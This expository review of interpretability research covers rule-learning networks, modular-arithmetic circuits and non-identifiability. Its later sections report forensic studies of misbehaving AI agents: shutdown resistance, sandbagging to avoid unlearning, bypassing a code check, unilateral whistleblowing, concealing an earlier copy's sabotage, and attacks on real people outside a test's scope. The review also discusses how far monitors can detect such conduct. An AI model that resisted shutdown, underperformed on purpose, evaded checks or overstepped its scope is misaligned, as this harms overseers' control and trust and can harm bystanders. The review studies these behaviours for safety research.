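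For the numbers 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a posterior of 0.89. The mixture for the retrained network gives it a weight of only 0.26, with 0.24 for "ending in 8" and 0.17 for "even numbers". If we count only these three rules and ignore guessing, the network's probability of a yes response would be about 0.43 for 16, 0.41 for 28 and 0.67 for 88. Bayes' rule would have given "ending in 8" a probability of zero, because it excludes 80.

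Lake and colleagues tested whether the method could recover a known rule. They gave numbers generated by a listed rule to a version of the network not yet trained on people's answers. The generating rule got the largest weight in 97.1% of cases for mathematical rules but only 1.9% for ranges. They had expected the low result for ranges because neighboring ranges, such as 20 to 40 and 20 to 41, are almost identical. In a similar task with logical rules about shapes and colors, the figure was 99.2%, although the program had to choose only among the rules in the test.

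All of these tests are M-closed, meaning that the right rule was on the list. But the retrained network may have learned unlisted rules from people, and Lake and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss such rules.

For example, 8, 80 and 48 all contain the digit 8, but "contains an 8" is not one of the 5,084 rules. Suppose a network said yes with certainty to the 19 numbers that contain an 8 and no to all the others. A mixture with half its weight on "ending in 8" and half on "from 80 to 89" would give 88 a probability of 1 and the other 18 numbers a probability of one half. Anyone who looked only at the weights would think the network was undecided between two rules, when it was confidently applying a third. The remaining divergence of 0.18 bits per number would reveal the error, as would the network's answers for those 18 numbers.

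Some people in the experiment may have used this rule. They accepted all the numbers in the 80s, which the retrained network did not predict. Lake and colleagues suggest that automated methods for interpreting networks might eventually discover new rules, which researchers could add to the Bayesian model's list.

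## Small networks that do arithmetic: rival algorithms and a missing third

Some small neural networks do only arithmetic. Their task is exactly defined, and researchers can run them on every possible input and study each weight. If a complete list of hypotheses is possible for any neural network, it should be possible for these. Yet the first explanations of them left things out, and researchers still disagree about what some of them compute.

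### Addition on a circle

The most studied task is modular addition, in which counting restarts from zero at a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, 10 plus 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add modulo the prime 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorized these, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the others right, so it must have learned a general method.

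Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers on circles and adds angles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network combines the sines and cosines of two angles by trigonometric identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

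where αₖ is the weight of circle k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The right answer, 1 o'clock, scores 1, its neighbors 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 numbers on one such circle, the neighbors of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell them apart reliably. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the circles had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbors −2.0.

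Several tests supported this account. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the network's loss, a measure of its errors, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. The Clock must multiply sines and cosines. A transformer can do this with attention, the component that controls how much each part of the input counts. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention at a constant in some of them. The networks with constant attention had no easy way to multiply, but they also learned to add perfectly.

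Their alternative, the Pizza, averages the two points on the circle and uses the direction of the midpoint. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the two sums are different. The formula is

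score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3 but 0.97 for 7 and 6, though both pairs add up to 1. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues separated the two algorithms with two measurements. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the network's representations of the first and second numbers. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two representations, so both changes have the same effect. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for their example network with constant attention and 0.33 for the one with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance is the share of the variation in the right answer's score that remains among pairs with the same difference a − b. It was 0.17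 with constant attention, where the difference mattered a lot, and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

On a single circle, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. A researcher who had only the Clock formula might have attributed the unexplained variation to noise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial data generated from the other. This figure follows from the extra factor |cos|, which has an average of 2/π and a mean square of 1/2, so the share explained is (2/π)² ÷ 1/2, or about 0.81.

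The two algorithms still did not account for all the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned to add perfectly arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work.

### A third shape

Other researchers adopted the same list of two algorithms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), for example, assumed that its transformer used the trigonometric algorithm because it had attention.

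Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then questioned whether networks ever learn the Clock in practice. They grouped all the neurons with the same frequency, rather than studying neurons one by one, and looked at the shape that the group's inputs trace out over every pair of numbers. The Clock should give a circle and the Pizza a filled disc. They found a disc in both of the example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, though the two types still differed by a small but statistically significant amount.

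They also found a shape that nobody had listed. If a network receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations together, the group traces out a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which records the two positions separately. Such a network's scores hardly depend on a − b, so distance irrelevance alone would probably classify it as a Clock. This complicates the findings of *Grokking Can Be Steered*. Its networks had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976, which is strong evidence against the Pizza, but the Clock is not the only alternative.

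McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both the Clock and the Pizza. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

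At first, McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use exact remainders when the modulus had suitable factors. With a modulus of 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. But the networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, along with others that did not, and neurons of both kinds looked much the same. With a modulus of 67, a neuron of frequency 11 that responds most strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to 6, 12 and 61. McCracken and colleagues call a group of numbers like this an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these groups, and a handful of frequencies together identify the answer.

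In many networks of up to four layers, replacing the neurons with simple fitted waves did not reduce accuracy, so the description fits well. It is so general partly because it doesn't specify how a network computes each wave, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a more detailed account of how single-frequency neurons combine. McCracken and colleagues also can't explain why some design changes make a network use far fewer frequencies, and they ask whether such a network learns something that they and earlier researchers have missed.

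A large model may reuse one mechanism across tasks instead of using a separate circle for each. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism as for ordinary sums, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A researcher who expected a circle of period 12 for months and one of period 7 for weekdays would not have included this mechanism in her list of hypotheses.

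### Shuffling five cards

Modular addition is the simplest case of a group, a set of reversible operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group. Researchers give a network two of these shuffles and train it to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Clock to such groups. A representation assigns each shuffle a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies the two matrices and compares the result with the matrix of every possible answer. In one representation, an answer's score is the number of cards it sends to the correct place, minus one. The right answer scores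 4, and every other answer scores at most 2. They did not work out how the neurons multiply the matrices.

Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm, based on cosets. One coset is the set of 24 shuffles that take card 2 to place 4. They found that a neuron's activation is close to zero when the right answer is in its coset. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of the shuffles outside the coset relative to those inside, so the network finds the answer by elimination.

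Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but left out how the neurons work together. Many choices of weights would silence a neuron when the right answer is in its set, but some would often silence it at other times too, and a network with those weights would perform badly.

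Their own explanation is easiest to follow with five cards. Each of the five places gets a different number, such as 1 to 5. The network needs 25 neurons, one for each combination of a card and a final place. The neuron for card 2 and place 4 takes the number of the place from which the second shuffle fills place 4, and subtracts the number of the place where the first shuffle puts card 2. If the result is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every shuffle that takes card 2 to place 4 by that amount.

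If the right answer takes card 2 to place 4, these are the same place and the difference is zero, so the right answer never loses points. Any wrong answer has five differences, one for each card. They add up to zero, because the calculation adds each place's number once and subtracts it once. But they are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the wrong answer loses points.

For other groups and representations, vectors replace the numbered places. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation, for a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. These sets also explain why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

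### Testing an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues then tested how much each explanation could prove about a network's accuracy. Their program takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only make it weaker. The program works as follows:

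1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of shuffles, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealized network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 3 and the real network could reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by as much as 4, the program can't count that pair, although the network may well get it right.

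Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy but takes no understanding. A good explanation should give a guarantee with less work. The ρ-set explanation saves time because its idealized network treats all pairs alike, so the program needs to run it only once. Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks.

| Explanation | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
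| None (run every pair) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks with no visible departure from the explanation | 91.7% | not reported |

The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half of all the networks. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with no guarantee, they found that many did not match the explanation. In terms of the cards, the places had different numbers for different neurons, or some combinations of card and place had no neuron.

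The guarantee measures absolute fit, so unlike a posterior, it could be zero for both explanations. This is how Wu and colleagues learned that their list was incomplete. The older observations about individual neurons had not revealed this, because they held in all 100 networks.

A low guarantee does not prove that an explanation is wrong. The coset account scored zero even though it is partly right. To turn it into a program, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for everything it left unspecified, and they concede that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh.

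A high guarantee is much stronger evidence. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with counterfactual tests on parts of the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results again favored the account. Passing the tests is therefore little evidence for the coset account, though failing them could have counted against it.

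The method has so far worked only on some very small networks. Even if one explanation gives a strong guarantee, another might give one just as strong.

### When too many explanations pass

If the right explanation isn't on the list, the researcher needs a new hypothesis. A different problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability, arises when several hypotheses on the list pass every test. The researcher then needs evidence or criteria to distinguish them.

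In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively and counted how many explanations passed their tests. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both always give the same answer, so only the network's internal workings could show which one it uses.

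They first looked for circuits that give the right output on their own and found 85 that do so perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could implement it. A match counted as perfect if changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed for a network of this depth. Both had perfect matches, 159 in total, so the network's internal workings did not show which algorithm it used either.

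The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because fewer neurons were left over for each task. Larger networks may have the same problem. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

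Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. That comparison is fair only if the explanations of a network also agree on every input that matters, not just the tested ones.

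Both problems can occur at once. Thousands of explanations may pass a weak test while the right one is missing from the list, so finding many that pass is not evidence that the list is complete.

### Stating the class of explanations and revising it

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who explain neural networks make similar mistakes. In one example, a simple classifier trained on the activations of BERT with random weights could distinguish positive from negative film reviews to some extent, even though that network can't have learned anything about emotions.

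The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. Researchers should state in advance which questions they will use the surrogate to answer, which surrogates they will consider, and how they will measure the surrogate's errors. They then choose the best surrogate in the class and report how uncertain the choice is and how much error remains. They should also run the same analysis on a suitable alternative, such as a copy of the network with random weights, to see whether it produces an equally good "explanation" there.

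This framework treats misspecification and non-identifiability as separate failures. For non-identifiability, the paper recommends narrowing the class of explanations or asking more searching questions, especially through targeted interventions. However, a narrower class is more likely to leave out the right explanation.

The uncertainty is also only about which surrogate in the class is best. Suppose a researcher fits only Clock formulas to one of the Pizza networks. She would probably find the same frequencies with different samples of inputs, so she would report very little uncertainty. Her only warning would be the quarter of the variation that the best Clock formula leaves unexplained. That is a good reason to report the remaining error along with the uncertainty, but the error would not tell her that the network uses the Pizza algorithm.

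Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus more on how researchers should revise the class. Their first principle is to treat the kind of thing used to explain a network, such as a neuron, a circuit or the shape of a group of neurons' activity, as a hypothesis. Other principles separate questions that researchers often confuse. A network may contain information without using it, and a component may affect the output without doing what researchers think it does. The last principle is to look for what stays the same across networks and then reconsider the original choice of what to explain them with. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did much the same when they moved from single neurons to groups and found one shape in networks that others had thought used two algorithms.

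Hu and colleagues illustrate their principles with past research, mostly from neuroscience, but do not test whether following them leads to better explanations. The principles also do not include a method for thinking of the next candidate explanation.

Networks learn modular multiplication as well as they learn modular addition, but researchers who looked for a few clear frequencies found nearly all of them at once and concluded that the method was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which they had arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, one can add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, 5. This is correct because 12 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 5. With the numbers in this order, the networks use only a few frequencies, because they multiply by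 adding exponents on a circle.

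## Why a language model misbehaved: motives that were not on the first list

Researchers can't test a language model as exhaustively as a small arithmetic network. When the model works as an agent, running commands, editing files and sending emails, they usually want to know why it took one particular action. Model forensics is the investigation of why an AI system did something worrying, and its hypotheses are motives. In this field, a "motive" is any simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across various situations, so the word doesn't imply that the model has wishes like a person's.

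They call a harmful action misalignment if the system knew the action went against the user's intentions, and a mistake if it didn't realize it was doing harm. Suppose a coding agent deletes the program that monitors it. If the agent was only trying to make the software run faster, a filter that asks a person to approve deletions may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it may find a way around the filter.

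### Interrupted in the middle of a task

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

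Self-preservation was the obvious explanation, since philosophers had long argued that staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. But the models had also been told to solve the problems, and a shutdown would have prevented that. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, studied a similar setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when the prompt warned it to comply, the model complied with the shutdown immediately in only 84% of runs. In the other runs, it wrote about finishing the problems or saving its progress in the reasoning it produced before acting. When they changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority over everything else and to explain how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when they told it that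 it would be erased and replaced by a newer model, which should have provoked a survival motive if there was one. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied under the original instructions if the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

These results are strong evidence against survival as a goal in itself, at least in this setup. They don't rule out resistance too rare to appear in 1,000 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also did not test Grok 4. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in 2% of Schlatter and colleagues' runs when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

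Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were confused about which instruction had priority. A critic suggested instead that the models worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing the task, but that this reason was too weak to override a clear instruction. Either way, models would resist shutdown when the instructions leave room for it, but not when the instructions are clear or the task is finished, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters when no instruction covers the situation, because a model that reasons as the critic suggests might then resist without being confused. The original researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to finish the task, and say they never claimed a survival motive.

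In another case, few people would have put the right explanation on a first list. Anthropic describes it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. When testers planted false and damaging stories about Anthropic in the model's web search results, the model made up search results. This looked like deception to protect the company. A closer look suggested that the model had mistaken the stories for a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads. The model had been trained to ignore prompt injections.

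During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators at the evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

### An email to investors

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz (2026), advised by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, studied several such cases in detail. In one, they asked Kimi K2.5, an open model, to improve an email asking investors to fund a company. A legal review among the company's documents showed that the company got 73% of its revenue from a government agency in Myanmar that used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding these concerns to the email. In others, it refused the task or improved the email without mentioning the surveillance.

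The researchers first replaced the troubling content of the legal review with routine material, and the rate of disclosure fell to zero. This showed that the model was responding to the surveillance and not to an accident of the setup. Next they read the model's written reasoning and listed six things that might explain its behavior. Five were possible motives for disclosing: a legal duty, protecting the investors, protecting the company, an ethical objection, and a belief that its instructions called for disclosure. The sixth was the prompt's statement that the workflow was automated and that people rarely checked the logs, which might make the model act on its concerns instead of leaving the decision to people.

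They ran counterfactual tests on most of these by changing the documents or the prompt.

| Change | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention of an automated workflow | 51% |
| Investors face no risk | 54% |
| The company's operations are lawful | 56% |
| Disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Several changes combined | about 3% |

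Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, about three times that of the changes about the law or the investors and twice that of removing the automated workflow. The warning about ruin tested whether the model was trying to protect the company, in which case the rate should have fallen sharply. A milder warning that disclosure would significantly damage the company left the rate at 64%. Singh and Kroiz concluded that protecting the company was not a significant motive. They did not separately test instruction following, because the model's reasoning usually cited its instructions as an argument against disclosure.

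### What a remaining rate can show

After the edit to remove the ethical content, the model still blew the whistle in 35% of runs, more than half the original rate. An investigator with only "ethical objection" on her list would know that either the list was missing a motive or the edit had left some of the ethical content in place.

Both were probably true here. When Singh and Kroiz asked the model to explain each change to the email, it gave an ethical reason in 84% of explanations before the edit and 26% afterward. The edit removed the mention of human rights, but monitoring vehicles can also raise ethical concerns. Some of the remaining 35% may therefore still have had an ethical motive, and the other motives on the list could account for much of the rest.

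A high remaining rate can show that the list or an edit was incomplete, but a low rate doesn't show that the listed motives are the right ones. Changing the documents removes the facts a motive responds to, and an unlisted motive may respond to the same facts. The combined changes lowered the rate to about 3%, but an unlisted motive could still explain the original behavior. In the legal review, routine material had brought the rate to zero in a single step without identifying any motive.

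### Why the effects did not add up

One of the smaller changes was to move the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden. By itself, this lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, which could have been chance. An investigator who tested one factor at a time would probably have concluded that the country made no difference. Singh and Kroiz also tried the switch to Sweden after making several of the other changes, with and without a cue in the documents that the company was misrepresenting its business.

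| | Client in Myanmar | Client in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation cue present | 18% | 13% |
| Misrepresentation cue removed | 19% | 3% |

Moving the client to Sweden lowered the rate by 5 points, and removing the cue raised it by 1. Making both changes gave a rate of 3%, not the 14% expected if the effects had added up. Singh and Kroiz suggest that the country mattered only when the model could no longer use the misrepresentation as a reason to disclose.

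Suppose, for example, that a behavior has only two motives, and each one independently produces it in half of all runs. With both present, the rate is 75%. Removing either one lowers it to 50%, a drop of 25 points, and removing both lowers it to zero. An investigator who removes them one at a time and adds up the drops gets 50 points. She may then look for a third motive to explain the other 25, even though her list is complete and the gap comes from adding the separate drops. Removing both motives together would reveal the mistake, but with six possible motives there are already 64 combinations to test.

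### One edit can change several things

To study the motive of protecting investors, Singh and Kroiz kept the documents the same and changed the email's recipient. The rate was 88% for the company's board, 65% for new investors and 56% for a company considering a takeover. It was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. They had expected a purely ethical motive to produce more similar rates. They concluded that the model was mainly protecting recipients who might lose money by acting on incomplete information.

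That conclusion is more specific than anything on the original list, and it fits the numbers reasonably well. But changing the recipient also changes what people normally put in an email. A person writing to a landlord might leave out the company's main client because it didn't seem relevant, whatever she thought of the surveillance. The test can't distinguish a motive to protect the recipient from a habit of including whatever is relevant to them.

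Singh and Kroiz also took 70 runs in which the model had warned the investors and asked it why. The model could answer that it was protecting the recipient, holding the company accountable, or doing something else, and it chose the first answer all 70 times. This supports their conclusion, but less strongly than 70 independent observations would, because the first answer described the situation in detail and "something else" gave no details.

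The legal tests had a similar problem. In a second scenario, the same kind of product tracked people the government wanted to relocate to make way for infrastructure. Citing specific laws that made this legal lowered the whistleblowing rate from 62% to 46%, but a general statement that everything was lawful lowered it to 33%. Singh and Kroiz don't know why the vaguer statement had the larger effect. They had added it to remove a reason for disclosure, but it also gave the model a reason to stay silent. The model seemed to stay silent because of legality in 43% of runs with the general statement, compared with about 20% in most of the other conditions.

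The model's account of its motives depended on how it was asked. When it explained its changes to the email, it cited protecting investors in 100% of cases, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. When it had to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first. The ranking agrees better with the counterfactual tests, so someone who had only the explanations would have put the motives in the wrong order.

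### Shortcuts and a missing cover-up

In another case, from the 2026 paper *Model Incrimination*, researchers asked whether a model knew it was acting against its user's wishes. They gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, a small coding job that included setting up an automatic check for a common type of programming error. The existing code already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the model from submitting its work. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by getting around the check. It chose to get around the check in 13% of runs, and in its reasoning it often remarked on how much work the fixes would take.

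The researchers predicted that if the model was avoiding effort, it would take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall steadily. They also predicted that if it had misunderstood the job and thought it should leave the errors alone, it would sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model has a real tendency to choose actions that take less effort.

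Finally, the researchers checked whether the model knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut. If it did, it might try to hide the shortcut. In one test, they let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. The narrow option would leave out the shortcut, and the broad option would reveal it. The model did not choose the narrow option more often after taking a shortcut than after doing the work properly.

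This is weak evidence of innocence, because a model that knew might still not have hidden anything. It might have suspected a test, misunderstood the options, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to conceal it. As an invented example, suppose an investigator starts with a 50% chance that the model knew, and assumes that a model that knew would hide its work in 20% of runs with a shortcut. If the model hides nothing in 20 such runs, the probability that it knew falls to about 1%. But if she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that even a model that knew would never hide anything in this test, the probability falls only to about 25%, and further runs cannot bring it below 25%.

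She would need a different test to lower it further. The researchers tried other approaches, but *Model Incrimination* reports that confounding factors still limited their confidence. The shortcut was real, but it is still unclear whether it counts as misalignment.

### Someone still has to think of the question

These investigations depend on reading what a model writes before it acts. The investigators think developers need to keep this text readable, while some other researchers think it is enough that an automated monitor can use it to answer questions about the model's behavior. The investigators argue that even an oracle that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about the model would not be enough, because someone would still have to think of the right questions.

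Twenty such answers can pick out one hypothesis from a list of about a million, but only if someone has written the list. In the case of the made-up search results, an investigator might have asked whether the model knew its results were false and whether its answer protected Anthropic. Correct answers to both questions could have strengthened her suspicion of deception. To clear the model, she would have had to ask whether it thought the stories were an attack.

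This objection holds for real monitors, which look for properties that somebody has specified, such as deception or sabotage, and can't answer questions like "Is the first letter of the true motive in the first half of the alphabet?" A perfect oracle could get around it, because an investigator could ask the oracle to spell out the best explanation. At five yes-or-no questions per letter, a sentence of 100 letters would take 500 questions.

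Another of Singh and Kroiz's cases shows the value of readable text most clearly. They gave DeepSeek R1, another open model, a simple math test and asked it to report anything suspicious. It found a note from an earlier copy of itself, which had made the questions too easy to keep developers from accurately assessing the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 often concealed this. The obvious candidate motives were loyalty to the earlier copy, an objection to weapons and a misunderstanding of what it had to report.

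In a control version, the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, and R1 concealed it in only 1 of 86 runs, so R1 could recognize that the note was relevant. In the original version, its reasoning suggested a motive other than those three. R1 wrote that it was the same model as the earlier copy and should therefore act consistently with the copy's decision. When the note came from a human developer instead, the rate of concealment fell from about 47% to 7%, a much larger drop than in the other models tested. An investigator with only a deception monitor would have known that R1 concealed something but had little reason to ask whether it was trying to be consistent with the earlier copy.

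### When the written reasons are bad

*Model Incrimination* treats a model's written reasoning as a rich source of hypotheses to test, even though it isn't always an accurate account of what produced the behavior. The tests can reject false motives that appear in the text, but investigators can still miss true motives that the model never writes down. This problem is growing because newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

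Bad reasons can also make misconduct look like a mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

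The model had reasoned that its targets were simulated, which would have been a natural excuse for attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave the same reason, but its arguments for it were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

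An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would have put "it thought the targets were simulated" first on her list. The direct questions show this explanation is inadequate but don't supply a better one. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause, though such reasoning had become less common over successive models.

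### Perhaps there is no single motive

Every list so far depends on the assumption that a model has motives stable enough to discover, which researchers acknowledge may be wrong. One part of a network might produce an action while another part represents the action as bad, with nothing to resolve the conflict for the model as a whole. A model that blackmails someone in a test might be unscrupulous only in that situation.

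After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated by reading a file with a secret number in it, Singh and Kroiz asked it whether reading the file was legitimate. It answered yes 80% of the time when the question continued its own run, but never when it was shown the same run as an outside observer. The model may have been making excuses for itself, or it may have had no settled judgment, so that its answer depended on the framing.

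A commenter on the study proposed asking which pattern of behavior the situation brought out and how easily that pattern changes, instead of asking what the model wants. Investigators can answer both questions with counterfactual tests, without assuming a lasting motive. But the answers are less useful to a developer, who needs to know how the model will behave in untested situations. One compromise is to define a motive as a simple factor that explains behavior across many situations. This definition allows for the possibility that no such factor exists, but an investigator will notice this only if she tests enough different situations.

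Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of deception and similar behavior in AI models read too much into what the models do. They attribute this partly to unclear concepts and too few tests of cause and effect. They want stronger evidence before such studies influence decisions about releasing or regulating models.

### How "it was confused" can win by default

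The same standard should apply to explanations that clear a model. Singh and Kroiz also studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Their models took an arithmetic test and read in the documentation that if they scored above 50%, developers would withhold them from use and remove their knowledge of arithmetic. R1 and o3 sometimes answered badly on purpose. They might have been trying to avoid these consequences, or might have taken the documentation as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

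Two changes stopped the sandbagging in both models, although neither change told the models to do their best. One was a note from the developers saying that the model wasn't supposed to see the rule about scores but that the rule still applied. After reading the note, a model trying to avoid the consequences would still have had a reason to fail, but a model that had taken the rule as a hint about what the user wanted would not. Singh and Kroiz wrote that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the behavior of both models.

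A researcher who had worked on an earlier, larger study of o3 objected. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score would lead to it losing knowledge or not being deployed, but not when the consequence was something else. If o3 had merely taken any stated consequence as a hint, it should have underperformed in the other cases too. The investigators replied that the prompt in the earlier study had mentioned deployment, which might have caused confusion only for consequences of that kind. The researcher then produced results for prompts without that phrase, with 200 runs per condition, and the pattern remained.

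The investigators accepted that these results answered their objection and withdrew their claim that confusion fully explained o3's behavior. They had based that claim on two tests designed for R1, without access to o3's full reasoning. They still considered the tests real evidence, because the changes specifically targeted confusion and had worked on o3 at the first attempt. The critic claimed only that o3 acted partly to avoid the consequences. Confusion and avoiding consequences could both have influenced o3, either in different setups or at the same time, which the withdrawn claim had ruled out.

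The critic worried more generally that investigators can almost always find some change to the prompt that makes bad behavior disappear. If they then conclude that the model was confused, they will usually miss a misaligned model. Even a model that deliberately sabotages its tests might stop under some rewording. A change that stops the behavior is evidence of confusion only if it would not have stopped a misaligned model, and the developers' note about the rule was meant to be such a change.

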